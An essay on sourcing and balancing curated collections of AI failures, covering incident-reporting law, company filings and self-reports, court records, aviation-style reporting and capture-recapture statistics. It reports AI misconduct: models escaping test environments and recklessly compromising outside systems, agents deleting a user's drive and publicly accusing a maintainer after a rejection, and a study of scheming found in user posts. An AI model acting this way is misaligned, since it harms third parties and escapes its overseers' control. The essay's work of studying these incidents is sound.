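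Finally, the editor should look for corrections, including any made long after the story was news. Corrections need checking too, since they may come from people the story embarrassed. In the drone case, the denials came from Hamilton and the Air Force. The Minab case has no final account to correct yet. An honest entry on the case would date each claim about AI, name whoever made it, and give the cause as unknown.

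## Where could cases come from other than the news?

Somebody often knows more about an AI failure than the newspapers do. For the Minab strike it is probably the Pentagon, and in other cases it may be a regulator, a company, a court or a user with a screenshot. An editor can look for cases there without waiting for a journalist to find them.

### Reports that the law requires

The European Union's AI Act contains the broadest legal duty to report AI failures. *Article 73*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually the company that developed it, to report any serious incident to the authorities of the country where it happened. The provider must report within 15 days of learning of the incident, within 10 if somebody has died, and within two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread breach of EU law.

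The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. Until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause. If companies obey these rules, officials will receive the kind of technical account that exists for the Tempe crash and for very few other AI failures.

The Act's definition of a serious incident, quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The firm notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. The Commission opened a consultation on draft guidance in September 2025, but had not issued the final version when the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* appeared the following summer.

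Digital Policy Alert lists the reporting duty in Article 73 as in force since 2 August 2026. But the duty applies only to high-risk systems, and in July the European Union postponed the rules that say which systems those are. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as employment, education and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Until those rules apply, it is unclear which companies must report.

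Many older systems will stay outside the rules even after those dates, unless their developers significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030, so the invented benefits office that underpays disabled people could run its program for years before the duty applied. Even then, the reporting deadline would start only once the provider or the office knew about the error, so the duty would make it harder to keep quiet about a known failure but would not help with one that nobody had noticed.

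Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, the kind behind the best-known chatbots, have a separate duty to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This duty has applied since August 2025. After the July 2026 amendment, the AI Office also receives some of the reports on AI systems that companies build on their own models, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

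The American laws are narrower. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report within 72 hours, starting on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Mengesha and colleagues point out that both laws apply to only a handful of companies and cover only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model. SB 53 sets the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, from one event. Neither law would have required a report on the Tempe crash or the faked pictures in Westfield.

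The public will see little of what companies report under any of these laws. The reports may contain trade secrets, private conversations or security flaws that somebody could still exploit, and companies would probably write less frankly if they expected the reports to be published. The reports are also meant to let officials act on a particular case. The European Commission lists building "public trust" among the aims of Article 73, but Mengesha and colleagues found no mandate to combine the European reports or share them publicly.

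Some information will still become public. National authorities must notify the Commission of every serious incident, so the Commission could at least publish totals. SB 53 requires California to publish an anonymised summary each year, starting in 2027. When the AI Office finds that a company has broken the rules, or accepts a company's binding promise to comply, it must publish the company's name and the main content of the decision. There may be few of these decisions, but they would suit a curated collection well because an official body will have heard the company's side and reached a finding.

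### What companies tell investors

Companies that sell shares to the American public already have to describe every "material" risk in their regular filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. A company that misleads investors can be liable. In principle, these filings are a public, compulsory record of what worries the makers and users of AI.

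Allmendinger and colleagues tested how much of the recorded harm appears in company filings. Of their 9,001 incidents, 1,901 involved a company with filings both before and after the event. They sorted the incidents into 24 types of risk, such as discrimination or security flaws, and checked whether the company had warned of that type. Language models did most of the reading of the 18,229 filings from 328 companies, and a human coder who labelled samples largely agreed with the results.

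In November 2024, for example, Google's chatbot Gemini told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut the traffic of independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Google's parent company, Alphabet, mentioned the first type of risk in its filings both before and after the incident, but never mentioned the second.

In half of the 1,901 incidents, the company had not disclosed that type of risk beforehand and did not disclose it in its next filing. Filings covered the type of risk in 67% of system failures (errors, breakdowns and attacks on a system), but in only 2% of what Allmendinger and colleagues call social system harms, such as disinformation, damage to the news media and the concentration of power.

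Big companies mention many risks, so some matches between their warnings and later incidents could be luck. To check, Allmendinger and colleagues shuffled the types of risk among each company's incidents within each year. By chance alone, companies would have warned in advance of 54% of the system failures and 29% of the social harms. They actually warned of 62% and 1%. Luck could explain much of their success with system failures, but it cannot explain why they so rarely warned of social harms.

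The most likely reason for that silence is financial. A person whose privacy a company has violated can sue or complain to a regulator, and the harm then becomes a cost that investors care about. When a search engine weakens a country's press, usually no individual has a claim. The size of the financial risk also matters. Amazon had warned of the relevant type of risk in only eight of its 150 incidents, perhaps because no single incident could noticeably affect its profits. Tesla, which depends much more on its driver-assistance software, had done so in 93% of its cases.

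Warnings in company filings have become more common. The share of incidents whose type of risk never appeared in them fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But a warning that software may make mistakes doesn't describe any particular mistake, and companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7%). When a filing had mentioned a type of risk before an incident, the company usually left the passage unchanged afterwards or revised it only in general terms.

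An editor who read all the filings would find many warnings and very few cases. The study cannot show how many failures appear only in filings, because it started from incidents already in the databases. Most incidents also fall outside securities law, since 6,771 of the 9,001 involved no company registered with the SEC. OpenAI, which was not registered, was linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

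Financial filings could contain more than this if the law required it. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research on American mines, where injuries fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. A safety record lists past events, so an equivalent rule for AI would give an editor cases as well as forecasts.

### What a company's own report can show

In July 2026, during an internal security test, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, Herbosch (2026) notes that OpenAI told both the public and the AI Office about the incident, and argues that the AI Act required a report in this case but may not in future ones.

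Anthropic began disclosing similar events on 30 July. The next day, Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026) reported that EU officials wanted developers to have tools for monitoring their systems. By September, Anthropic had described four cases in which its Claude models entered real outside systems during security tests. The models' instructions described the setting as a simulation, but somebody had misconfigured it and left it connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

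An outsider could hardly have written this account. The owner of one of the systems might have noticed an intruder, but would not have known what the models had been told or which clues they had ignored. The lesson depends on those details. The models carried on despite signs that the systems were real, so the failure concerns how they behave when they are unsure whether a system is real, as well as how the test was set up. Without those signs, the failure would lie almost entirely in the set-up.

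Anthropic also decided which tests to search, what to count as an incident, when to publish and how much of the models' records to release. Its admission of recklessness is fairly strong evidence, since the company had nothing obvious to gain from it. The finding about concealment favours the company, so a careful editor would want an outsider to check it against the records. The four cases are not a full list, since they leave out a separate incident reported by British government testers.

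Outside investigations and questions from officials can fill some of these gaps. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an investigation on the Hugging Face incident in August. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November that the European Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. An editor who uses a company's report should look for a second account of this kind and say so if there is none.

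### Searching what users post

Researchers can also look for failures that neither a company nor a journalist has described. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched conversations and screenshots that people had posted on X (formerly Twitter) for examples of scheming. They define scheming as an AI system covertly pursuing goals that its developers or users do not share. They wanted examples from ordinary use because most evidence of scheming comes from experiments, where the researchers may have prompted the behaviour.

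Their software collected posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI, included an image or a link to a chatbot conversation, and contained either a word related to scheming or an expression of shock, surprise or fear. A cheap language model, instructed to keep anything doubtful, then discarded clearly irrelevant posts. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the rest and scored the evidence in each from 0 to 9. Posts that scored 5 or more counted as credible, and the last step merged those about the same event.

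| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Posts collected | 3,391,950 |
| Posts kept by the first model | 183,420 |
| Posts scoring 5 or more | 895 |
| Separate incidents | 698 |

About one post in 4,900 led to an incident. Only 0.5% of the posts the first model selected reached a score of 5 from the second model, so nearly all of them were false alarms by the second model's standard. Shaffer Shane and colleagues had planned for this, because a false alarm at that stage uses only a little computing time, while a discarded post can't be recovered.

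It is less clear how many of the final 698 are false alarms. The researchers compared the scoring model with two human experts on 52 posts. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, the model scored 0.77 against the experts' joint judgment, and the experts scored 0.70 against each other. So the model scores posts about as well as a specialist does. But a specialist who sees only a screenshot may not know whether it is fake, or whether the system was deceiving its user or just following instructions badly. About three quarters of the incidents scored exactly 5, a level that allows for partial evidence, minor behaviour or some doubt about credibility.

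Most of the cases also involve less than the word "scheming" implies. Behaviour was counted if it was either covert or contrary to the user's wishes, and it did not have to be both. In one case, a coding tool deleted everything on a user's drive, including years of photographs, after the user asked it to clear a cache. A misunderstanding explains this at least as well as a hidden goal does. In the only incident to score 8, an agent offered a change to matplotlib, a widely used piece of free software. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. An editor could check this case unusually well, because the maintainer wrote his own account and the agent's owner released its instructions.

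The search found many failures that the news had missed. Shaffer Shane and colleagues report that the AI Incident Database contained only a small fraction of them. Five months of posts on one website produced nearly half as many incidents as that database had collected by the spring of 2026. Many were small and technical and caused no lasting harm, so no newspaper would have reported them.

But the search has its own selection bias. Users of X include many programmers and AI enthusiasts, so the results contain many cases about coding tools and presumably very few about hospital systems. People often cannot share what they see at work. The search terms also favoured posts by people who were shocked or frightened, so the selection still depended partly on emotion, though on a single user's rather than a crowd's.

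Monthly incidents rose from 65 to 319 over the period, while the number of posts the first model kept rose only 1.7-fold. The systems may have been misbehaving more often. But several companies also released new agents in those months, and more people were using them, so the same rate of misbehaviour would have produced more incidents. The researchers could not separate these explanations because they did not know how many conversations went normally.

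Anyone can read the original posts until their writers take them down, and the paper gives the identifying numbers of its examples. Other researchers could use the same method to look for other failures that users can recognise and capture in a picture. The method would not find a credit model that penalises certain postcodes, because a rejected applicant sees only the rejection.

### Collecting court decisions

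Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public list of court decisions about material that AI invented. A case qualifies if a court or tribunal found, or clearly implied, that somebody had relied on such material, most often citations to decisions that do not exist. *Mata v. Avianca* is the famous example. By November 2025 the list had more than 500 decisions from many countries, and courts have kept finding such filings.

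Each entry gives the court, the date, the kind of person responsible, what the AI had invented and what the court did about it, usually with a link to the decision. An editor therefore starts with a judge's finding, which most entries in the AI databases lack. Charlotin lists cases whether or not a newspaper covered them, so many are dull, and they often involve people who had no lawyer. Some ended with a warning and others with a fine.

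The dull cases help anyone who wants to draw a lesson from *Mata*, where the lawyers acted in bad faith. By comparing hundreds of other decisions, an editor can see what courts do when a lawyer admits the mistake at once.

The list still misses every invented citation that nobody noticed, or that a lawyer withdrew before the judge had to mention it. Some courts do not publish their decisions, and others publish them in places that are hard to search. A rise in the total may also mean that judges have started checking citations more carefully. The list of decisions may be fairly complete for some countries, but it cannot show how many court filings contain material that AI invented.

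The method works because courts write down their reasons and an invented citation is easy to define and check. It would suit other disputes that regularly reach a judge, such as wrongful arrests after a mistaken face match, but not harms that people rarely sue over or cases that companies settle in private.

### Confidential reports in aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their clearance to approach the airport near Washington and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

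The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded with a programme for reporting such narrow escapes. Pilots were reluctant to confess to an agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which knows about aircraft and has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System accepts reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew.

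NASA's analysts read each report and can telephone the writer with questions. They then remove names and other identifying details. The FAA may not use the reports to punish anyone, unless they concern accidents or crimes. Someone who breaks a rule by mistake and reports it within ten days will also normally avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns of the violation another way. Pilots therefore have a selfish reason to report as well as a public-spirited one.

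The system has received about two million reports. NASA puts only some of them into a public database and prints a small selection in a monthly newsletter called *Callback*, grouped around a theme such as fatigue or confusing instructions. The newsletter is perhaps the closest thing in safety work to a curated collection, and its editors have a large archive to choose from. NASA warns users of the database that voluntary reports cannot show how common a problem is. They can show only the minimum number of times it has happened.

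A similar system for AI could collect the cases that all the other sources miss. Before the Tempe crash, one of Uber's test drivers could have used it to report that the cars routinely encountered jaywalkers. An engineer today could use it to report a dangerous fault that colleagues found the day before a product's release.

A reporting system for AI would have to differ from the one for pilots in several ways. Pilots mainly fear the regulator, so the FAA can offer them useful protection. Someone at an AI company is more likely to fear being fired or sued for breaking a confidentiality agreement, and only a law could remove that fear. Immunity from fines would attract few reports while there are so few rules to break.

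Pilots also see both what they did and what happened next. With AI, the engineer may understand the fault but not learn whom it hurt, and the person it hurt does not know what went wrong. An AI reporting system would need to take reports from both and match them. To establish the cause, it would often need the logs that Ezell and colleagues want companies to keep. An employee who sent those in could be giving away customers' private conversations.

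Anonymity may be the hardest part of NASA's reporting system to copy. Many airlines fly the same aircraft, so NASA can remove an airline's name and leave a lesson that others can use. Only a few companies build the most advanced AI models, and any expert may be able to identify the company from a description detailed enough to be useful. The company might then be able to guess who wrote the report just from knowing who had worked on that model. Staff at an AI reporting system could hold such a report until similar ones had arrived from several companies, but they might not have time to wait if the fault is dangerous.

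## Can editing and statistics correct a skewed selection?

Better sources give an editor more cases, but the editor must still choose among them, and some kinds of failure will still reach the editor far more often than others. Good editorial habits can make the choice fairer and let readers check it. Statistical methods can estimate how many cases never reached the editor, but only under assumptions that do not always hold for AI failures.

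### Rules, reserved places and quiet cases

An editor who writes the inclusion rules before looking at the cases is less able to bend them to include a favourite. Atherton and McGregor tell editors of the AI Incident Database what they should normally leave out, including forecasts, mistakes that occurred only in testing, and stories that involve AI in name only. Thousands of complaints that a chatbot is offline also do not count as an incident unless the outage did real damage. That rule counters selection by outrage, because users' anger alone is not enough to get a case included.

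Written rules make a selection consistent, but not necessarily balanced. The database's rules require a specific event, so editors who follow them will keep excluding slow and scattered harms.

An editor can partly correct this skew by reserving places for neglected kinds of harm. In a collection of forty cases, ten might cover harms that seldom reach the newspapers, such as benefit payments that are slightly too low. *AI Incident Collection*, an explainer from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, likewise recommends collecting data on small, frequent problems as well as rare, severe ones. But the editor may then fill each reserved place with the most famous example of its kind. For benefits, that would probably be the Dutch childcare scandal, which brought down a government.

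Pairing each famous case with an ordinary, little-known one reduces that risk by giving readers something to compare it with. *Mata v. Avianca* could appear beside a decision from Charlotin's list in which the lawyer admitted the mistake at once, and the Tempe crash beside a Californian collision that no newspaper covered. It is safer to draw the ordinary case at random from all the matching entries in a register, because an editor will be tempted to choose the one that makes the neatest contrast.

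### Letting readers check the choice

Readers of Pitaval could not find out which trials he had considered and dropped. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) disclose much more about their selection in *The Agent Incident Registry*, which describes a catalogue of failures and security flaws in AI agents. They searched 17 kinds of source, found 602 candidates and removed 115 duplicates. Each of the remaining 487 records has a source and a supporting word-for-word quotation. They kept another 52 leads, for which they could not retrieve a source, in a separate "quarantine" and excluded them from all statistics. They also saved every decision to merge two candidates so that others can check the count.

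An editor of a curated collection could go further and publish a one-line reason for each rejection. Readers might notice, for example, that the editor had rejected nearly every case from outside the United States for lack of evidence. The published reasons still wouldn't cover cases that nobody had submitted.

Having several editors helps only if they work separately. For one of the AI Incident Database's classification schemes, two people independently classify the harm in each incident, according to the database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page. Colleagues then review the results, and somebody checks a random sample before publication. In the agent registry, by contrast, the second reviewer could see the first one's labels. A high rate of agreement would therefore have meant little, so Kumar and colleagues don't report the rate.

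Even independent editors will differ. Paeth and colleagues found that better definitions and examples reduced disagreements between annotators but could not remove them, partly because people bring their own culture and experience to the work. Such disagreements are a nuisance when classifying incidents but can be useful when choosing them. If three editors independently pick forty cases each from the same pool, the cases only one of them picked give some idea of that editor's taste. But three editors who read the same newspapers may agree on nearly everything and all miss the same failures.

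A public log of corrections is the simplest of these remedies. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to correct errors openly and to leave a note if they change which event an entry covers. If later evidence undermines the claim that AI was involved, editors may have to reclassify or remove the entry. Corrections can also change the statistics. When editors merge two names for the same company, its incident count rises although nothing new has happened, so researchers need to record the date they used the database. A log may also reveal bias. If most corrections soften accusations against one unpopular company, the editor has probably been too ready to believe such accusations.

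### Harms that are not single events

Some failures do not fit an ordinary entry, no matter who edits it. Paeth and colleagues reviewed more than 750 incidents in the AI Incident Database to find out which ones its editors had the most trouble with.

One difficulty is dating the harm. In the Dutch scandal, officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Outsiders can't tell exactly when officials began using the algorithm, and the harm has no clear end, since many of the families' children went into foster care. The database has a single entry for the whole scandal, though one could argue for an entry per family.

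Under the database's current rules, editors use the date of the harmful event or, in a long episode, the date of the first known harm. If they cannot establish either, they may use the date of a lawsuit, the first public report or, as a last resort, the article itself. These substitutes are sensible, but they can make an old harm look recent. Slow harms are the hardest to date, so a graph of incidents by year will probably place many of them too late.

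A translation program can make the same offensive mistake for thousands of people, and editors don't have time to write an entry for each case. The database therefore uses the term "variant" for a separate incident that involves the same system as an existing entry and has similar causes and harm. Reports often contain too little detail even to identify variants. For example, a single entry covers an American investigation into Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents, because the reporting wasn't detailed enough to tell the accidents apart.

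The hardest cases are harms to society as a whole. YouTube's recommendations reportedly showed more videos alleging election fraud to people who already doubted the result of the 2020 American election. This may well have harmed public debate, but whether it harmed any particular viewer is unclear. Paeth and colleagues wrote that the database takes a broad view and includes such cases.

The October 2026 rules appear to be stricter. Under them, a study that finds a statistical pattern but no identifiable events counts as an issue, not an incident, until somebody finds the incidents behind it. This helps keep composite narratives out of the count, but it also means anyone who counts only incidents will miss many of the most widespread harms.

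Finally, some facts are impossible to recover. A company may have lost the logs, or never kept them, so even a law requiring it to report would leave gaps. Nobody can observe whether the same harm would have happened without the AI system. To handle this uncertainty, annotators using one of the database's classification schemes mark each technical cause as "known" or "potential" and give their reasons. The editor of a curated collection could easily do the same.

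### Weighting the cases

Statisticians often correct an uneven sample by giving more weight to the kinds of case it tends to miss. A case that had a one-in-ten chance of getting into the record counts as ten cases. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator gives each recorded case a weight of 1/*p*, where *p* is its inclusion probability, and adds up these weights to estimate the true total.

Suppose a record contains 90 dramatic failures and 10 diffuse ones. All the numbers in this example are invented.

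| Kind of failure | Cases in the record | Inclusion probability | Estimated real cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatic | 90 | 0.5 | 180 |
| Diffuse | 10 | 0.01 | 1,000 |
| Diffuse, with a lower probability | 10 | 0.002 | 5,000 |

Diffuse failures make up 10% of the record but about 85% of the estimated total. If their inclusion probability is really 0.002, there are 5,000 of them and they make up 97% of the total. Readers cannot tell from the record which probability is right, because it would contain the same ten diffuse failures either way.

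The ten recorded cases could also easily have been five or eighteen by chance, so even if the probability of 0.01 is exactly right, the true number of diffuse failures could plausibly be anywhere from about 500 to 1,800. Weighting is therefore least reliable for the neglected kinds of harm, which need it most. If nobody ever notices a harm or recognises AI as its cause, the probability is zero, so the record has no cases to weight and the estimate will be zero however many failures there are.

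Polling companies can use weights with some confidence because they draw their own samples and know the chance of picking each person. Nobody draws the sample of AI failures that reaches the news, so the chance that a given failure will be covered is not known in advance. A researcher could estimate that chance for self-driving cars from California's collision reports, but the estimate would not apply to credit-scoring programs in Spain.

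Another approach is to give a range instead of guessing the probabilities. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) recommends this for studies of whether more automation leads to more harm, and notes that the range widens as the share of unreported incidents grows.

The same reasoning applies to the invented record. If its 100 cases are half of all the failures that happened, the missing 100 could all be dramatic or all be diffuse, so diffuse failures make up between 5% and 55% of the total. If the record contains only a tenth of all failures, the range is 1% to 91%. Both ranges accurately reflect the uncertainty, but the second is too wide to be very useful.

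### Comparing two lists

Researchers can sometimes estimate a total from two incomplete lists without knowing in advance how likely each case was to be included. Ecologists developed the method to count wild animals by catching, marking and recatching them. *Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence* (Lum and Ball, 2015) explains how it works for killings, and the Strauss Center's *No News Is Good News* describes a proposal by Hendrix and Salehyan to use it for other under-reported events.

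Suppose one list of AI failures has 1,500 cases and another has 600, and that 300 cases are on both. (These numbers are also invented.) The first list caught 300 of the 600 cases on the second, which is half. If it caught half of all the others too, its 1,500 cases are half of the total, so there are 3,000 in all. As a formula:

total = (cases on the first list × cases on the second) ÷ cases on both

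The two lists together name 1,800 different cases, so the method implies that another 1,200 are on neither.

The simplest version of the method assumes that the population does not change while people compile the lists, that every case has the same chance of getting onto a list, and that being on one list does not affect the chance of being on another, according to a presentation on the website of the National Academies, which advise the American government on science. AI failures violate at least the last two assumptions, because a fatal crash is more likely than a biased credit score to get onto any list, and journalists and editors copy from one another.

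Suppose there are 6,000 failures, but newspapers cover only 3,000 of them. Both lists draw on newspapers, and one picks up half of the covered cases while the other independently picks up a fifth. The lists will then have 1,500 and 600 cases, with 300 in common, as before. The formula again gives 3,000, which is the number of failures the newspapers covered, because the other 3,000 don't appear on either list.

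In 2015 the US Bureau of Justice Statistics compared two lists of people killed by American police. 1,681 deaths were on both lists, 1,939 only on one and 1,704 only on the other. From the overlap, using the more detailed version of its method, the bureau estimated that there were 7,427 killings over eight years, of which 2,103 were on neither list.

Lum and Ball, of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, thought this was too low. In 26 of the 50 states, the compilers of one list had relied entirely on the media to find killings, and a death prominent enough to be reported was probably more likely to be on the other list too. Nobody can measure how closely two lists are connected without a third, so Lum and Ball used figures from Colombia, Guatemala, Kosovo, Sierra Leone and Syria, where researchers had three or more lists of killings. In every country, most pairs of lists overlapped more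 than they would have by chance.

If the American lists were connected to a similar degree, the police killed about 10,000 people, and the lists missed 47% of them instead of 28%. Even this estimate leaves out places that reported no data. It also assumes that American records resemble those from wars and other conflicts abroad, so it shows the direction of the error more reliably than its exact size.

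Trying this with the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor would raise the same problem, because Mengesha and colleagues think they draw on largely overlapping sources. Kumar and colleagues decline to estimate the number of missing cases from their 115 duplicates because their sources overlapped and they had not sampled those sources at random.

Missed matches push the estimate the other way. If a researcher fails to recognise 60 of the 300 shared cases in the invented example, the estimate rises from 3,000 to 3,750. Keeping doubtful matches separate, as Allmendinger and colleagues did, would therefore inflate this kind of estimate.

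With more than two kinds of source, researchers can allow for some of the connections between them. In *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route*, Zens and Sigman (2026) used a United Nations agency's database of 1,562 fatal incidents between 2014 and 2025, in which 25,712 people died or went missing. They noted whether each incident had reached the database through international organisations, governments, charities or the media, and fitted a statistical model in which these sources can depend on one another and on the number of deaths. They estimate that there were 2,170 to 2,952 incidents and 31,922 to 41,413 deaths in total. Small incidents were the most likely to go unrecorded.

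The AI Incident Database also attaches its sources to each incident, so a researcher could sort them into news reports, court papers, company statements and so on, and try the same kind of estimate. But the recorded sources may be incomplete, a problem Zens and Sigman acknowledge in their own data. A single team compiled the whole migrant database, and if it already had a United Nations report of a sinking, it may not have recorded a newspaper article as well. The newspapers would then appear to have missed the sinking. Contributors to the AI Incident Database likewise stop searching when they have enough reports. Estimates of this kind can also cover only the cases that a database might have picked up, so they reveal little about harms that none of its sources would ever notice.

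### Harm per conversation

Even a complete count of failures would not show whether a technology was becoming more dangerous. That also requires the exposure, meaning the number of occasions on which the harm could have happened. Mengesha and colleagues estimated both failures and exposure in their study of American chatbots and self-harm. They counted a conversation as exposure if somebody sought support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and as harmful if the chatbot failed to discourage such thoughts, whether or not the person came to any harm afterwards.

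They worked out the figures month by month:

1. They took published figures for ChatGPT's weekly users and filled in the missing months with straight lines.
2. They scaled these up to cover other chatbots, using shares of web traffic, and assumed that 18% of users were American. This gave about 34 million weekly users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.
3. They assumed that 0.15% of users had a relevant conversation each week, as OpenAI had reported for ChatGPT in October 2025.
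4. They applied a rate of bad responses based on OpenAI's tests of its own models: 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 as a multiple of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | 3 |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% | 0.56 |

There were more harmful conversations in 2025, but each relevant conversation was less likely to be harmful. (The paper prints the last calculation upside down, as 3/1.7, which would be about 1.8. The correct division is 1.7/3, and with less rounding the answer is 0.56.)

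Many of the assumptions hardly affect this ratio. If the true share of users with suicidal thoughts were 0.3% in both years, the numbers of relevant and harmful conversations would both double, but the harmful share would stay the same. The improvement comes almost entirely from the fourth step, so it depends on one company's tests of its own products on difficult conversations, and on the assumption that other companies' chatbots improved just as much.

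That assumption may be too generous. If a third of the relevant conversations in 2025 were with rival chatbots that still responded badly 60% of the time, there would have been about 5 million harmful conversations. The harmful share would still have fallen, but only to 70% of its earlier level instead of 56%.

Yearly totals also hide the changes within 2025. The same inputs imply roughly 31,000 harmful conversations a week in January 2024 and 29,000 a week in December 2025, although there were seven times as many users by then. Most of the harm in 2025 came before the new models arrived in August. Someone who saw only the yearly figures would think the number of harmful conversations was still rising at the end of the year, but by this estimate it had fallen sharply.

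Mengesha and colleagues sort such results into four groups according to whether exposure and harm per exposure are rising or falling. They call this one "mitigating" because exposure is growing while harm per exposure is not. To allow for error, they assumed each harm figure could be off by a factor of 2 and each exposure figure by a factor of 1.5, and drew many random values within those limits. "Mitigating" received a weight of 58.6% and "escalating" 9.8%, while the remaining 31.6% was unclassifiable. The evidence favours an improvement but is far from conclusive, and the error factors of 2 and 1.5 are rough guesses.

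The label would also be misleading on its own, because the number of harmful conversations rose by about 1.6 million. It doesn't distinguish adults from teenagers either, though most of the well-known deaths involved teenagers. Many teenagers use companion chatbots, which are designed to agree with the user and may not have improved in the same way as ChatGPT.

The harm that a language model attributed to entries in the AI Incident Database grew at least 5,000-fold from 2024 to 2025, almost entirely because of two composite narratives. In the main estimate, harm grew 1.7-fold. Mengesha and colleagues regard the two results as consistent because both went up. But one of the narratives is based on the same OpenAI statement that gave them the 0.15%, so the database is not really independent support.

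*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the study of insurance for AI agents, attempts a broader comparison of the same kind. Its appendix combines incidents, lawsuits and reports from OpenAI and Anthropic into one index, and user numbers, messages, computing and business spending into another. From 2023 to 2025 the first index rose almost fourfold and the second nineteenfold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. The researchers repeated the calculation 45 times, leaving out one or two sources each time, and the ratio fell in 44 of them. It rose only when they left out both public sources, the AI Incident Database and the lawsuits, a result they attribute partly to missing company data for 2023.

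This evidence is weaker than it looks, because leaving out sources can show whether the result depends on one of them, but not whether they all err in the same direction. If journalists stop reporting routine failures, as the study suggests they may, the ratio will fall even if the systems are no safer. The only comparison within a single company shows a much smaller fall. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold, while its users' messages grew 5.8-fold. But that comparison is also biased, because a company that looks harder for abuse will find more of it.

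### Testing a collection's balance

An editor could use these methods to test a finished collection by comparing it with a register and with surveys that do not depend on the news. Before counting anything, the editor should settle on the categories, such as the kind of harm, the country and how the case came to light. The comparison might look like this, with invented figures:

| Kind of harm | Collection of 40 cases | Register | Survey of the public |
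|---|---|---|---|
| Death or injury | 50% | 15% | 1% |
| Fraud and faked images | 20% | 50% | 40% |
| Unfair decision by a program | 20% | 15% | 25% |
| Wrong or dangerous advice | 10% | 20% | 34% |

The difference between the first two columns comes from the editor, who has given deaths a far larger share of the collection than they have in the register. The difference between the register and the survey comes mostly from the filters that determine which harms become news. Reserving places for unfair decisions seems to have helped in this example, since their share is 10 percentage points below the survey's in the register but only 5 points below it in the collection.

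Small differences mean little in a collection this size. An editor who drew forty cases at random from the register would expect about six deaths or injuries, but could easily get anything from two to ten. Twenty is far outside that range, so it must reflect a preference.

The other two columns also have faults. MIT runs a tracker that could supply the register's figures, using a language model to sort the AI Incident Database's entries by type and severity. But MIT warns on the tracker's website that voluntary reporting makes the data uneven and that any patterns are only indicative. Surveys work well for harms that people recognise. Mengesha and colleagues recommend them, along with companies' own data, for harms that are very common or too private to be reported, such as sexual deepfakes and conversations about suicide. But people cannot report in a survey that a program rejected them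 if they don't know it did. Somebody would have to inspect the program's decisions directly to find those harms.

Comparing two collections can be useful even if neither is representative. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests for AI agents. Every test involved an attacker, but the registry contained 92 failures in which nobody had attacked the system. Developers who relied on those tests alone would not have checked for such failures.

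The registry also offers a good way to check whether a finding depends on a few sources. Among the 336 cases in which a generative AI agent acted, 24% involved actual harm and the rest were mostly demonstrations of what could go wrong. When Kumar and colleagues left out the website that supplied the most cases, the share with actual harm rose to 31%, and without the ten largest sources it was 40%. An editor could likewise remove each newspaper or contributor in turn and see whether the collection still supports the same lessons.

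A collection does not have to match the survey. Its editor may have a good reason to include many deaths, for instance that investigators have documented them best, and can explain this in an introduction. The test only makes the preference visible, and it cannot detect a preference that the categories leave out. A table of French trials by type of court, for example, would not have revealed Pitaval's fondness for disputes over parentage. Someone other than the editor should therefore choose at least some of the categories.

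The editor's taste also affects which cases seem instructive, and no weighting can correct that, because nobody knows how likely a particular editor is to find a particular case interesting. Filling some of the places by lottery could expose the effect. If ten of the forty cases were drawn at random from a combined list of 9,001 incidents, every incident would have the same known chance of selection. The editor would have to write up ten failures that no one had picked for their lessons, and readers could compare them with the thirty the editor had chosen.
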